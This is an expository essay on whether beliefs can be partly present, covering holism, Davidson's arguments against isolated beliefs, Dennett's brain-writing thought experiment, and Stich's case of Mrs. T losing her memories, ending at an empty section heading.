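# Can a belief be partly present? Holism about the mental and Dennett's "sorta" beliefs

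## What would it mean for a belief to be partly present?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" broadly, for the attitude of taking something to be true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives the examples of believing that 2 + 2 = 4, that God exists and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. People also don't have to be thinking about something to believe it. Most people believe that they have a head, for example, but go years without thinking about it.

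Many philosophers also hold that nobody can have just one belief. On this view, called holism, a state counts as a particular belief only if whoever has it also has other beliefs, wants, fears and similar states. If one can have more or fewer of these other states, then an infant, a dog or a computer program that has some of them might seem to have the belief in part. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word "sorta" for such cases. His critics answer that a state either is a belief or is not one, and that no state is almost a belief. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because both "partly believes" and "holism" have more than one meaning.

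### Belief, attitude and content

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, uses the example of the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Suppose that a woman called Ruth has this belief. Its content is that there is beer in the fridge. Other people can have different attitudes with the same content. Her flatmate hopes that there is beer in the fridge, and her sister, who thinks Ruth drinks too much, fears it. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that a "that" clause can state. The wording of the clause matters less than what it expresses, so a German who says "Bier" and "Kühlschrank" can have a belief with the same content as Ruth's.

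What is it about Ruth that makes it true that she believes this? Three accounts matter for the dispute over partial presence.

According to representationalism, Ruth believes that there is beer in the fridge if her mind stores a representation with that content and can use it when relevant. When she wants a cold drink, she retrieves the representation, reasons about what to do, and walks to the kitchen. Jerry Fodor, one of the account's best-known defenders, took such representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought".

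Dispositionalists look instead at how Ruth would act, reason and feel in various circumstances, which they call her dispositional profile. On their view, she believes that there is beer in the fridge if her profile matches the one typical of that belief closely enough. Someone with the typical profile goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, says "yes" when asked if there is any there, and is surprised if the shelf is empty. Whether Ruth has the belief doesn't depend on what mechanism in her head produces this pattern.

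Interpretationism ties belief to successful explanation by an observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act on them. He argues that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour.

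These accounts differ over how natural it is to think that someone can partly have a belief. Dennett imagines someone who insists that "either you believe there's milk in the fridge or you don't", and who likens having a belief to having a virus, an internal fact that a good enough physiologist could check. Others liken it to having style or talent, where the answer to whether someone has it depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett refuses to choose between these views, holding that belief is perfectly objective but discernible only to someone who adopts the predictive strategy.

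Of the three, representationalism fits the virus comparison best. A mind either stores a given representation or does not, and Schwitzgebel wonders what it would mean to half-store one. But the account does not rule out gradation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody stores a separate representation for each. A common reply is that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they have stored. Quickness is a matter of degree, so some cases are unclear. Ruth surely believes that there is beer in her kitchen, but it is less clear that she believes that there is a fermented cereal product within a mile of the town hall, though she could work it out. Fred Dretske, another representationalist,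 required an integrated set of inner states that track the environment and guide behaviour. He thought the question of exactly how rich the set must be was about where to draw the boundary of a term.

### Four meanings of "partly believes"

The most familiar meaning is low confidence. Ruth bought beer on Friday, but her flatmate had friends round on Saturday, so Ruth now thinks it only fairly likely that any is left. Philosophers often measure confidence on a scale from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A standard way to set Ruth's number is to take the most, in dollars, that she would pay, or should pay, for a bet that returns one dollar if there is beer and nothing if there isn't. If she thinks beer three times as likely as no beer, she should pay up to 75 cents, and her confidence is 0.75.

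Writers on probability call this number a "degree of belief", or speak of "partial belief". *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* contrasts these levels of confidence with flat-out belief, which is either present or absent. "Confidence" is the safer word for what the bets measure, because a high number does not guarantee a belief. Many people find it natural to say that the holder of one ticket in a huge fair lottery does not believe that she will lose. She treats the matter as open, although her confidence in losing is 0.9999. Yet she may be much less confident that her son is at school and still believe it outright.

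"Partly believes" can also mean that someone is in a state that meets some of the conditions for belief but not others. Suppose Ruth says, sincerely and without hesitation, that there is beer in the fridge, yet every evening she stops to buy beer on the way home and is puzzled to find the shelf full. She is ready to assert that there is beer in the fridge but not to act on it, even though she isn't unsure of anything. A small child who announces that her father is a doctor, with little idea of what doctors do, falls short in another way. A state's degree of believing is how far it counts as a belief at all, which the betting scale doesn't measure.

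There are also borderline cases, in which the word "believes" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Schwitzgebel describes forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it easily. Later he could only have picked it out from similar names, and less and less reliably, until he had forgotten it entirely. The belief did not drop out of his mind at any precise moment. He had earlier named such conditions in *In-Between Believing* (2001), where he also argued that accounts framed in terms of confidence do not capture them.

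Someone can meet some of the conditions for having a belief without being a borderline case of having it. If acting on a belief were strictly required for having it, then Ruth with her shopping bag would plainly not believe that there is beer in the fridge, however much else she had in common with people who do. But if the conditions form a loose cluster, and no single one is essential, then missing a few of them makes her a borderline case. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of these pictures of belief is right.

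Lastly, someone may be in a state that resembles belief but is not belief. Acceptance is the clearest of several such states that philosophers have described. Bas van Fraassen argues that a scientist can accept a theory, base her research on it and reason from it without believing that it is literally true. She behaves much as a believer would, but on van Fraassen's account her acceptance is a different attitude, which may be complete, rather than a weak or incomplete belief in the theory.

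Philosophers can describe the same case in more than one of these ways. People with Capgras delusion say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a relative or close friend. Many of them go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. Gregory Currie, among others, concludes that such delusions are not beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti argues that they are, and Andy Egan places them in between, with some features of belief but not others. These philosophers agree about how the patients behave but disagree about what a state needs in order to be a belief, so more observation of the patients might not resolve their disagreement.

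### Certainty without understanding

Confidence and degree of believing are easiest to tell apart when someone is certain of a sentence she barely understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person with no training in chemistry who believes that boron is a chemical element but knows very little else about it. In a more extreme version, the person saw the word on a periodic table at school and would bet her house that the sentence "Boron is a chemical element" is true. Yet she cannot say what an element is, name anything boron does, or think of any way the world would differ if the sentence were false.

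A student can be certain that the sentence "Boron is an element" is true while knowing almost no chemistry. But if believing that boron is an element involves drawing some conclusions from it and knowing roughly what would count for or against it, she can do hardly any of that. A chemistry course can't make her more confident, because she is already certain, but it can increase the degree to which she believes what the sentence says.

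One might reject that description and say that before the course she had no belief about boron, but fully believed that the sentence "Boron is a chemical element" is true. Or one might say that she fully believed from the start that boron is a chemical element. Several philosophers who want to credit dogs with beliefs lean toward this second view, comparing a dog's understanding of trees with the thin understanding people have of some of the things they hold beliefs about. We can't tell from the case alone which reading is right. But her shortfall isn't a lack of confidence on any of them, so a theory that grades confidence doesn't yet settle whether believing itself comes in degrees.

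### Three doctrines called holism

Holism about the mental is the view that a state can be a belief with a given content only if it is part of a larger set of beliefs and other attitudes. If holism is true, Ruth could not believe that there is beer in the fridge without any other beliefs about drinks, kitchens or cold. Atomism is the opposing view that a belief could in principle have its content without any other beliefs. Block reports in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that Fodor even insisted that a mind could have exactly one belief.

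The definition leaves open how many other beliefs a belief needs. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, defines the strongest version, "content holism", as the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts of a given kind depends in part on the content of every other thought of that kind. Two people could then share one belief only if they shared all their beliefs, and Ruth, on learning that it is raining, would lose every belief she had and acquire a new set. Ludwig argues that this doctrine contradicts itself, and he doubts that anyone has seriously held it. He uses "molecularism" for the weaker claim that having a belief requires having some others from a range of related beliefs. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that the content of a belief can depend on all of a person's other beliefs without shifting every time the person changes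 their mind, just as the result of an election depends on all the ballots but seldom changes when one ballot does.

Two other doctrines are called holism. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that evidence tests theories only as wholes. In a line that Block quotes, he wrote that statements about the world "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". Suppose Ruth believes there is beer in the fridge, but opens it and sees none. She can give up her belief, or she can keep it and suppose that her flatmate has pushed the bottles behind the milk. What she sees is evidence against her assumptions taken together, but it does not settle which one to drop. This thesis is about evidence, and it could be true even if each of her beliefs had its content independently of the others. Ludwig makes a similar point about interpreting other people. An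 interpreter has to weigh a whole theory of what a stranger thinks against the evidence, but an astronomer has to do the same with a theory about comets, and it does not follow that something can be a comet only if there are other comets.

The remaining doctrine is meaning holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so that a change in any one changes all the rest. The usual argument starts from the inferences speakers make, which link "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and so on to every word in the language. Since a dog has no words, meaning holism does not apply to it, but holism of the mental bears directly on whether the dog can believe anything.

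One doctrine can lead to another, but each such step needs an extra premise. Block shows that Quine's claim about evidence leads to meaning holism if we add the logical positivists' view that the meaning of a sentence is its method of verification. Anyone who rejects the positivist view can accept Quine's claim without accepting meaning holism. Block also treats holism about words and holism about beliefs as two aspects of a single view. This is reasonable enough for adult speakers, whose beliefs and sentences are linked, but less helpful for creatures without language.

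Holism about the mental, by itself, seems to make beliefs hard to have. Donald Davidson used it to argue that a dog barking up a tree does not believe there is a squirrel in it, because the dog's mind is too simple to support the network of other beliefs this one would need. But such networks vary in size, so the same doctrine also seems to make belief a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ani and Sanjay, who both believe that salmon are fish, though Ani thinks whales are fish too. If Ani's other opinions drifted until she held that a "fish" is an earthly animal in regular contact with Martians, she and Sanjay would plainly no longer share a belief about salmon, although both would still say "salmon are fish". Yet it seems artificial to pick out one step at which they stopped sharing it. Some holists conclude that beliefs are similar to varying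 degrees and seldom exactly the same.

That conclusion needs care, because the lack of a sharp line between Ani's belief and Sanjay's does not prove that every small difference of opinion counts. As Block remarks of a related argument, nobody infers that all men are bald from the lack of a sharp line between bald and hairy men. Besides, Ani fully believes something at each stage of her drift, though how closely her belief resembles Sanjay's varies. For a belief to be only partly present, surrounding beliefs would have to be missing, and Ani's are merely odd.

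Suppose Ruth believes that there is beer in the fridge, and then loses her related beliefs one at a time, including that beer is a drink, that fridges keep things cold, and that bottles stay where people put them. If holism is true, she no longer believes that there is beer in the fridge once all the related beliefs are gone. Either that belief disappears when she loses one particular related belief, and it is hard to see why it should be that one, or there is a stretch in which she has some of what the belief requires and lacks the rest.

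## Why can nobody have just one belief?

Fodor held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language of thought. On this view, someone who learns that giraffes are mammals gets a new sentence in the brain, and a person's beliefs together form a kind of library. In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett tests the idea by imagining a neurosurgeon who has learned this language. To give a patient the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland, she writes that one sentence into his brain. Dennett had told the story earlier in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975).

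When the patient wakes up, the surgeon asks whether he has any brothers or sisters. If the operation has gone well, he says he has an older brother living in Cleveland. She then asks for the brother's name.

The patient might make up details, saying that his brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. Dennett argues that the surgeon has then wired in something that generates many beliefs, not just one. Or the patient might catch himself, say that he has no brother, and wonder why he said he did. Then the surgeon has not wired in a belief at all, because whatever she put there vanished as soon as he thought about it. Dennett also considers a patient who keeps repeating the sentence mechanically while still saying that he is an only child. He thinks we would suspect something odd in the patient's brain rather than conclude that he believed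 he had a brother.

The patient who catches himself does not seem to have had the belief even for a few seconds. People do sometimes lose beliefs that fast, as Ruth does when she opens the fridge, sees an empty shelf and stops believing that there is beer in it. But she has learned something that counts against her belief, and she will admit that she was wrong. The patient has learned nothing new. He treats what he said as a slip of the tongue, and he wants to know why he said it, not how he came to be mistaken about his own family.

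The patient who invents Alfonso is a less clear case. Perhaps the surgeon did add just one belief, and the patient came up with the others when she questioned him. He could also have answered that he has never met his brother and doesn't know his name, a possibility Dennett leaves out. Someone who learns from a lawyer's letter that he has a half-brother is in this position. He doesn't need to invent a job for the half-brother, but he will conclude that one of his parents had another child, and he may wonder about the will. If the patient drew no conclusions of this kind, he would again be repeating a sentence like a parrot. So Dennett's list of outcomes is incomplete, but the missing outcome isn't one in which the surgeon adds an isolated belief.

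But the patient in the story already knows what brothers are and that Cleveland is a city. So even if Dennett is right about him, the story shows only that nobody can add a belief to a mind without connecting it to beliefs that are already there. It doesn't show that no mind could have just one belief. Dennett also doesn't explain why beliefs need these connections, except to say that it is in their nature, but Davidson tried to give a reason.

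### Davidson's argument from content

Davidson argued for holism in several essays, including *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He did not number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. What makes a belief the particular belief it is, and a belief at all, is that it has a certain content.
2. A belief has its content only because of its place among the believer's other beliefs.
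3. So a state with no other beliefs around it would have no content.
4. So a state with no other beliefs around it would not be a belief.

The last two steps follow from the first two, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or step 2.

Step 1 is easiest to see in an example Davidson takes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so the two beliefs differ in content even though they are about the same tree.

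Few philosophers would deny this about people. With the dog, one might try to avoid the issue by saying only that there is a certain tree and the dog thinks the cat went up it. Davidson replies that a speaker who says this doesn't have to describe how the dog thinks of the tree, but still implies that the dog thinks of it in some way. So we can ask what that way is.

Davidson says it seems impossible for the dog to think of it simply as a tree unless the dog has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He doesn't think any particular belief on this list is required, but he says that without many beliefs of this sort, there would be no reason to identify any belief as being about a tree.

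This is his main support for step 2, though it is more a challenge than a proof. An atomist can answer that if trees reliably cause an inner state in a creature and other things don't, that link makes the state a belief about trees, whatever else the creature believes. Fodor defended a view of roughly this kind. Davidson himself says in a later essay that attitudes owe their content both to their relations to other attitudes and to their relations to the world through perception. Step 2 must therefore mean that a belief has no content without the person's other beliefs, not that those other beliefs settle its content by themselves.

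Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson thought every belief has many causes, and that something has to determine which of them the belief is about. Suppose Ruth looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is an oak in the garden. The causes of her belief include the oak, the light it reflects, the changes in her eyes, and the man who planted the tree, but her belief is only about the oak. Davidson's eventual answer was that two creatures have to respond to the same object and to each other, as when a learner points and asks "What's that?" and a teacher says "A cormorant". The belief is about the object where their lines of sight cross. This answer requires a second creature, but it doesn't obviously require any more beliefs. An atomist who could pick out the right cause in some other way would still have no reason to accept step 2.

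Davidson also offers a reason based on logic. Thoughts have logical relations to each other. If the cat went up the oak, for example, then something went up the oak. He argues that a thought can't change its place in this network without becoming a different thought. That seems right, but it is a point about what follows from a thought, and the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms even if a student who believes the axioms has never heard of the theorems. To get to step 2, Davidson also needs the claim that anyone who has the thought must believe some of what follows from it. This is plausible, since it would be very odd to say that Ruth believes the cat went up the oak if she had no opinion on whether anything had gone up anything. But atomists deny this claim, so the logical relations between thoughts can't settle the matter.

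Someone who accepts the whole argument can still grant some abilities to a creature without a network of beliefs. Davidson says that such a creature might tell colours and shapes apart, learn to get more food, and react to new things as it has come to react to similar ones, but he doesn't count any of this as belief. He also grants that there are borderline cases, although he thinks the difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none is dramatic.

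### Related beliefs, desires, and a background of truth

Davidson writes that propositional attitudes "come only as a matched set". He has at least three requirements in mind, and the argument from content supports some of them better than others.

Davidson's example of a cat going up an oak best supports the requirement that a believer have other beliefs on the same subject. Davidson says that to believe the cat went up the oak, he needs beliefs about cats and trees in general, such as that cats can climb trees, and about the situation, such as that the cat he saw running a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood. He would need the same sort of beliefs to wonder whether the cat went up the oak, or to hope or fear that it did.

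Davidson also thinks that a believer must have attitudes of other kinds, such as desires and intentions. In his theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it, we explain what someone does by pairing a belief with a desire. A man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. The belief alone would not explain why he flipped it. Ruth, who believes there is beer in the fridge, will go into the kitchen if she wants a beer, but may stay out if she is trying to stop drinking. So to work out what a dog believes from what it does, we also have to work out what it wants.

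But this reasoning is about how beliefs lead to action and what evidence other people have for them, not about their content. Ruth's belief has the same content whether she wants a beer or is trying to avoid one. The argument from content doesn't rule out a being that believed thousands of things and wanted nothing. It would never do anything, so nobody could tell what it believed, but it would still hold each belief along with many others.

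It is also unclear which attitude the others depend on. Davidson gives belief the central role in *Rational Animals*. But Marcia Cavell says in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he treats desire as the most basic attitude in interpreting someone in an essay from 1984. The two claims are compatible, since the attitude most useful to an interpreter need not be the one that all the others presuppose.

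Pérez (2005), in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, doubts that the attitudes are as closely tied together as Davidson claims. She cites evidence from developmental psychology that children usually understand what it is to want something by the age of two, but don't understand what it is to believe something until about four, when they can see that a person might act on a false belief. But this evidence is about children's concepts of wanting and believing, and a three-year-old without the concept of belief might still believe that there are sweets in the drawer, and want some. The evidence counts more directly against Davidson's separate claim that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, which he uses to argue that thought requires language.

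Finally, Davidson requires a person's beliefs to be mostly coherent and, at least on familiar matters, mostly true. He says that anyone with even one propositional attitude must have "a largely correct logic". He accepts that people are often irrational, but he thinks they can be irrational only if they are mostly rational. The patient who insists that he is an only child with an older brother shows why someone might agree. If he contradicted himself like this about everything, we wouldn't know what to say he believed.

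Philosophers disagree about how coherent a person's beliefs must be. Davidson allows that someone might hold two contradictory beliefs, as long as they stay in separate parts of the mind. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, argues that even this requires too much consistency. He describes an imaginary community called Gullible, whose members feel morally obliged to believe whatever anyone tells them, and so have contradictory beliefs on a great many subjects. O'Brien thinks we could still understand them, because we know about their situation and their moral code. If he is right, believers can be much less consistent than Davidson thought. But the people of Gullible have a great many beliefs, perhaps more than we do, so the example doesn't support the idea that a person could have only one. It might have troubled Davidson more than other holists, since Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*,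 quotes him as saying that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint". Malpas thinks holism should cover much more than that.

The demand for truth sounds stranger, because people are wrong about so many things. But Davidson argues that a mistake has to be about something. Someone who thinks that oaks are evergreen is wrong about oaks only because most of the other things she believes about oaks are true. If she also thought that they had fur and chased cats, we would start to wonder whether she was thinking of oaks. The same doubt arises about Ani once she thinks that her "fish" are in touch with Martians. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, shows that Davidson also used this requirement to argue from the fact that people have certain beliefs to conclusions about the world outside their minds. One can accept that nobody has just one belief without accepting this further argument.

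### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's case for coherence and truth relies on an imagined situation he calls radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a man whose language she has never heard, and she has no dictionary or translator. She has to work out both what he means and what he believes.

These two tasks are hard to separate, even when someone says something simple. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson considers a speaker who says "The candle is out". The speaker must intend to say something that is true if and only if a particular candle is out, and must believe that these sounds will do that. He probably doesn't think about any of this, but he couldn't have said the sentence without the intention and the belief.

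As Ellis describes Davidson's method, the interpreter starts without knowing what her speaker intends or believes. She can hear what he says and see what is going on around him, and Davidson assumes that she can also tell when he holds a sentence to be true. Suppose he holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past, and at no other time. It would be natural to guess that the word has something to do with rabbits, but the guess is good only if he believes there is a rabbit nearby, which she doesn't know yet. If he takes the rabbit for a ghost, "Gavagai" might mean "There's a ghost".

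Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe how an interpreter seems to go round in a circle, since she needs to know a speaker's beliefs to work out what he means, and needs to know what he means to work out his beliefs. Davidson's solution is to hold the beliefs steady by having her assume that they are mostly true and that the speaker reasons much as she does. This is the principle of charity. It lets her match what he says to what is going on around him, starting with remarks about things they can both see and moving on to harder cases. She will sometimes have to conclude that he is wrong about something. But Davidson thinks interpretation requires charity, because if she started by supposing that the speaker was wrong about everything, nothing he said would be evidence for anything.

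### What beliefs are, and how observers identify them

Even if an interpreter has to attribute many beliefs to a person in order to attribute one, it doesn't follow without a further premise that the person must have many beliefs in order to have one. A doctor might be able to diagnose measles only from several symptoms together, but a patient can have the virus before showing any of them. Davidson sometimes writes as if he were talking only about attributing beliefs, for example when he says that "we identify thoughts" only by locating them in a network of related beliefs. Pérez reads him this way. The first premise in her reconstruction is that attributing one attitude to someone makes sense only if we attribute others as well.

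Davidson thinks that someone can have good grounds for attributing a belief to a thing that doesn't have it. He imagines a person who doesn't know what a heat-seeking missile is and watches one chase a plane. This person might have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson says the person would be justified in thinking so, but wrong.

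Davidson gets from how we identify beliefs to what they are by assuming that, in favourable circumstances, an observer can tell what someone believes. If a creature has a belief, a well-placed observer could find out that it does. She could find this out only if the creature behaved, or would behave, in a complex pattern that many beliefs and desires together would explain. So a creature without such a pattern has no beliefs. Davidson says that this does not commit him to behaviourism, the view that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. He also thinks observation is not the only way to find out about a belief, since people usually know their own beliefs without observing anything.

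But he also says he won't defend the assumption, and his opponents have no reason to grant it. Someone who thinks having a belief is like having a virus can say that a creature might have a single belief that never shows up in any pattern of behaviour. The creature would then have the belief even though no observer could discover it.

Davidson would reply that this is the wrong picture of belief. According to Ellis, he thought that we have the concept of belief because we need it to make sense of each other. An interpreter who assumes that a speaker agrees with her will sooner or later find him holding true a sentence that is false as she understands it. She can reinterpret his words, but sometimes it makes more sense to say that he has made a mistake, and she needs the concept of belief to say that. On this account, people really do have beliefs, but an interpreter who knew everything about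 how a person would behave, and in what circumstances, would miss nothing about what he believes. Cavell makes a similar point in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality*, saying that we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like. If that is true, a person must meet the same conditions to have a belief as he must meet for others to interpret him as having it.

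Ellis looked through Davidson's writings for an argument for his view of interpretation and found very little. What he did find relied on facts about interpretation, which tell us about the nature of belief only if we already accept Davidson's view. Davidson once held that all understanding of other people's speech involves radical interpretation, even when they speak our own language. That would have helped to explain why philosophers should care about radical interpretation, which is otherwise an unusual situation, but he later gave the claim up. Ellis concludes that Davidson's view is unsupported, though he doesn't claim that it is false.

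So an interpretationist has good reason to accept Davidson's argument, but other philosophers need a different one, and dispositionalists have one. Part of the profile they look for in Ruth is that she would go to the fridge if she wanted a beer and thought nobody would mind. She couldn't have dispositions like this if she had no other beliefs and wanted nothing. This argument also explains what is wrong with the patient who repeats his sentence like a parrot, without relying on any claims about interpreters.

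Representationalists can resist holism for longer. They too expect a belief to be available for reasoning, and the patient can't infer much from "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" without other beliefs to combine it with. But they can say that the sentence the surgeon wrote already means that the patient has an older brother in Cleveland, even if it doesn't yet do anything a belief does.

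## How many other beliefs does one belief need?

The surgeon in Dennett's story adds one sentence to a mind already full of beliefs. Stephen Stich's *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983) describes the opposite case, in which nearly everything disappears from a mind and one sentence is left. The case is about Mrs. T, a real person who worked for Stich's family when he was a child.

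Mrs. T followed politics as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how it had affected politics at the time. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differs from the House, then what a president does and who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, when asked "What happened to McKinley?", she still said that he was assassinated. But she couldn't remember what dying is, or say whether she had died herself. She didn't know what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, or whether McKinley was alive or dead.

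Stich supposes that the disease erased her memories but left her reasoning untouched. Almost everyone he has asked says that she clearly no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

Stich uses this answer against one form of representationalism. On that theory, a stored sentence counts as a particular belief because of how it would interact with perceptions, behaviour and other mental states, including states the person doesn't actually have. This seems right for Otto, who has never heard of Socrates. He can share the belief that all men are mortal with people who know Greek philosophy, because he would conclude from it that Socrates was mortal if he learned that Socrates was a man. But the theory also implies that Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated, because her stored sentence would do everything it used to do if someone restored her other memories. Stich concludes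 that, according to common sense, whether a person has a belief also depends on which other beliefs they actually have.

Otto and Mrs. T both lack some related beliefs, but this matters only in her case. Either she has lost too many, or she has lost ones of a kind that Otto still has.

Her case is an imperfect example of a mind with one belief. She says she used to know all that, so she still has beliefs about her own past, and she understands the questions well enough to answer them. But her case comes much closer than that of the surgeon's patient, who knew what brothers were.

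### Losing twenty beliefs one at a time

Suppose that Mrs. T once had twenty beliefs connected with the assassination, such as that McKinley was president, that somebody shot him, that assassinated people die, and that the dead don't come back. She loses them one by one. Three claims about her all look true:

1. With all twenty, she believes that McKinley was assassinated.
2. With none of the twenty, she does not believe it.
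3. Losing one of the twenty never turns someone who believes it into someone who doesn't.

But these claims can't all be true. If she believes it with twenty other beliefs, then by the third claim she also believes it with nineteen, then with eighteen, and so on down to none, which the second claim denies. This has the same form as the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. Stich asks in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a later chapter of the same book, at what point Mrs. T's belief stopped having the same content as his, and finds no satisfying answer.

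Someone who thinks that a belief is either there or not can reject the third claim and say that one particular loss, perhaps the thirteenth, ended Mrs. T's belief, though nobody could have told which it was. Some philosophers say the same about removing grains from a heap. This view fits the comparison between having a belief and having a virus, but biology explains when a patient is free of a virus, and it is hard to see what would make the thirteenth loss special. One loss could be special if some of the twenty beliefs were more important than others. Perhaps Mrs. T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated when she forgot that assassinated people die, and would have stopped then whatever else she remembered. That would explain the sharp cut-off, but it requires a distinction between essential and inessential connections.

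One can also say that she clearly believes it with eighteen of the twenty, clearly doesn't with two, and is a borderline case somewhere in between. Nobody then has to find the loss that ended her belief. But the borderline range has no obvious edges, so finding the loss that first made her a borderline case is no easier.

If believing comes in degrees, each loss leaves Mrs. T believing a little less, and twenty small losses add up to a complete one. The third claim sounds true because no single loss makes much difference. The losses needn't all count equally, since forgetting that the dead stay dead would presumably weaken her belief more than forgetting the assassin's name. We still have to decide when to say, without qualification, that she believes it, and if we pick a point on the scale, we again have to explain why it should be that point. But this is now a question about when to use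 the word "believes", and the scale already describes how her mind changed.

Stich himself describes Mrs. T's state in much this way, writing that it became "less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated". But he separates the question of whether a state is a belief from the question of which belief it is. For him, a state is a belief because of its general causal role: perception and inference produce it, and it combines with desires to produce action. Which belief it is depends on how it compares with other people's beliefs. So on his account, Mrs. T could still have had a belief of some sort when she no longer had the belief that McKinley was assassinated.

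Stich doesn't always separate having a different belief from having no belief. He imagines a man called Paul who, by some freak, gets a single sentence of far-future physics into his head, one that says hydrogen atoms are "single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". Paul sometimes says this but can do nothing else with it. Stich thinks that in ordinary terms Paul's isolated sentence "hardly counts as a belief at all". If so, taking away enough of a belief's connections to other beliefs leaves a state that falls short of being a belief, not just a different belief.

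Lastly, an atomist can reject the second claim by denying that the connections matter. Fodor called his version "informational atomism", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* reports that he thought the concepts that words express have no inner structure. On his view, if Mrs. T's concept of assassination was still linked to assassinations in the right way, it kept its content after her other beliefs had gone.

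Even so, atomists don't have to say that she went on believing. If she could no longer have recognised an assassination, or understood a report of one, her concept may have lost its link to assassinations when she lost her memories. An atomist could then agree with the people Stich asked that she no longer had the belief, and add that her other beliefs had mattered only because they maintained that link.

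Atomists have trouble explaining mistakes, however. Suppose Ruth sees a fox at dusk and thinks "There's a cat". Both foxes and cats can cause this thought, so why is it a false thought about a cat and not a true thought about a cat-or-fox? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers, including that only what causes the thought in good viewing conditions counts, or only what caused it while she was learning the word. It reports that atomists disagree about which answer is most promising. *Dispositions Indisposed* (2000) argues that Fodor could get the right answer, if at all, only by considering what else a person is thinking at the time, and that this would mean giving up atomism. It is also hard to see what in the environment could give "unless" its content.

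### If every connection counts

Fodor and Ernest Lepore put a dilemma to holists in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). Either all of a belief's connections to other beliefs help determine its content, or only some do.

Ruth used to think that dogs make good pets, and now thinks that they don't. We would say that she has changed her mind. But if everything she believes about dogs helps determine what she is thinking when she thinks about them, her new belief has a slightly different subject from her old one, so there is no single claim that she once accepted and now rejects. For the same reason, a neighbour who says that dogs do make good pets isn't contradicting her.

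The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several more consequences of this kind. Ruth couldn't tell her neighbour anything new, since he would understand her exactly only if he already believed everything she believes. She couldn't validly draw a new conclusion from her own beliefs, because the words in the conclusion would no longer mean what they had meant in the premises. Psychologists want to say that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink from it, but if no two people have that belief, the generalisation doesn't cover a group.

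This version of holism also has an odd implication for Mrs. T. If the content of her belief depended on everything else she believed, she lost that belief as soon as she forgot anything, even something as trivial as where she had put her knitting. The strongest form of holism therefore implies a sharp cut-off at the start of her illness, rather than making belief a matter of degree.

This is the form of holism that Ludwig thinks contradicts itself. Applied to beliefs, his argument runs as follows:

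1. Two of a person's beliefs are different only if it is possible to have one of them without the other.
2. If each of a person's beliefs has its content partly because of every other, it is not possible to have any one of them without all the rest.
3. So no two of a person's beliefs are different, and nobody has more than one belief.
4. But holists say that every believer has many beliefs.

The first step allows some beliefs to depend on others. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal. These are still two beliefs, because people can believe that something is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe. The problem arises only when, in every pair of beliefs, each depends on the other.

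Holists often picture beliefs as nodes in a network, each getting its content from its place among the others. Ludwig answers that we would need a way to count the nodes before we knew their contents. A representationalist may offer to count sentences stored in the brain, one for each belief. Ludwig replies that marks count as a particular sentence only because someone treats them that way, so sentences can't be what makes two beliefs different in the first place. He says this is only the sketch of an argument. Fodor would not accept it, because he thought that processes in the brain respond to the form of its sentences without an interpreter. A holist who counts sentences might escape the contradiction, but she would still have to explain how Ruth changed her mind about dogs.

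### Similar beliefs instead of shared ones

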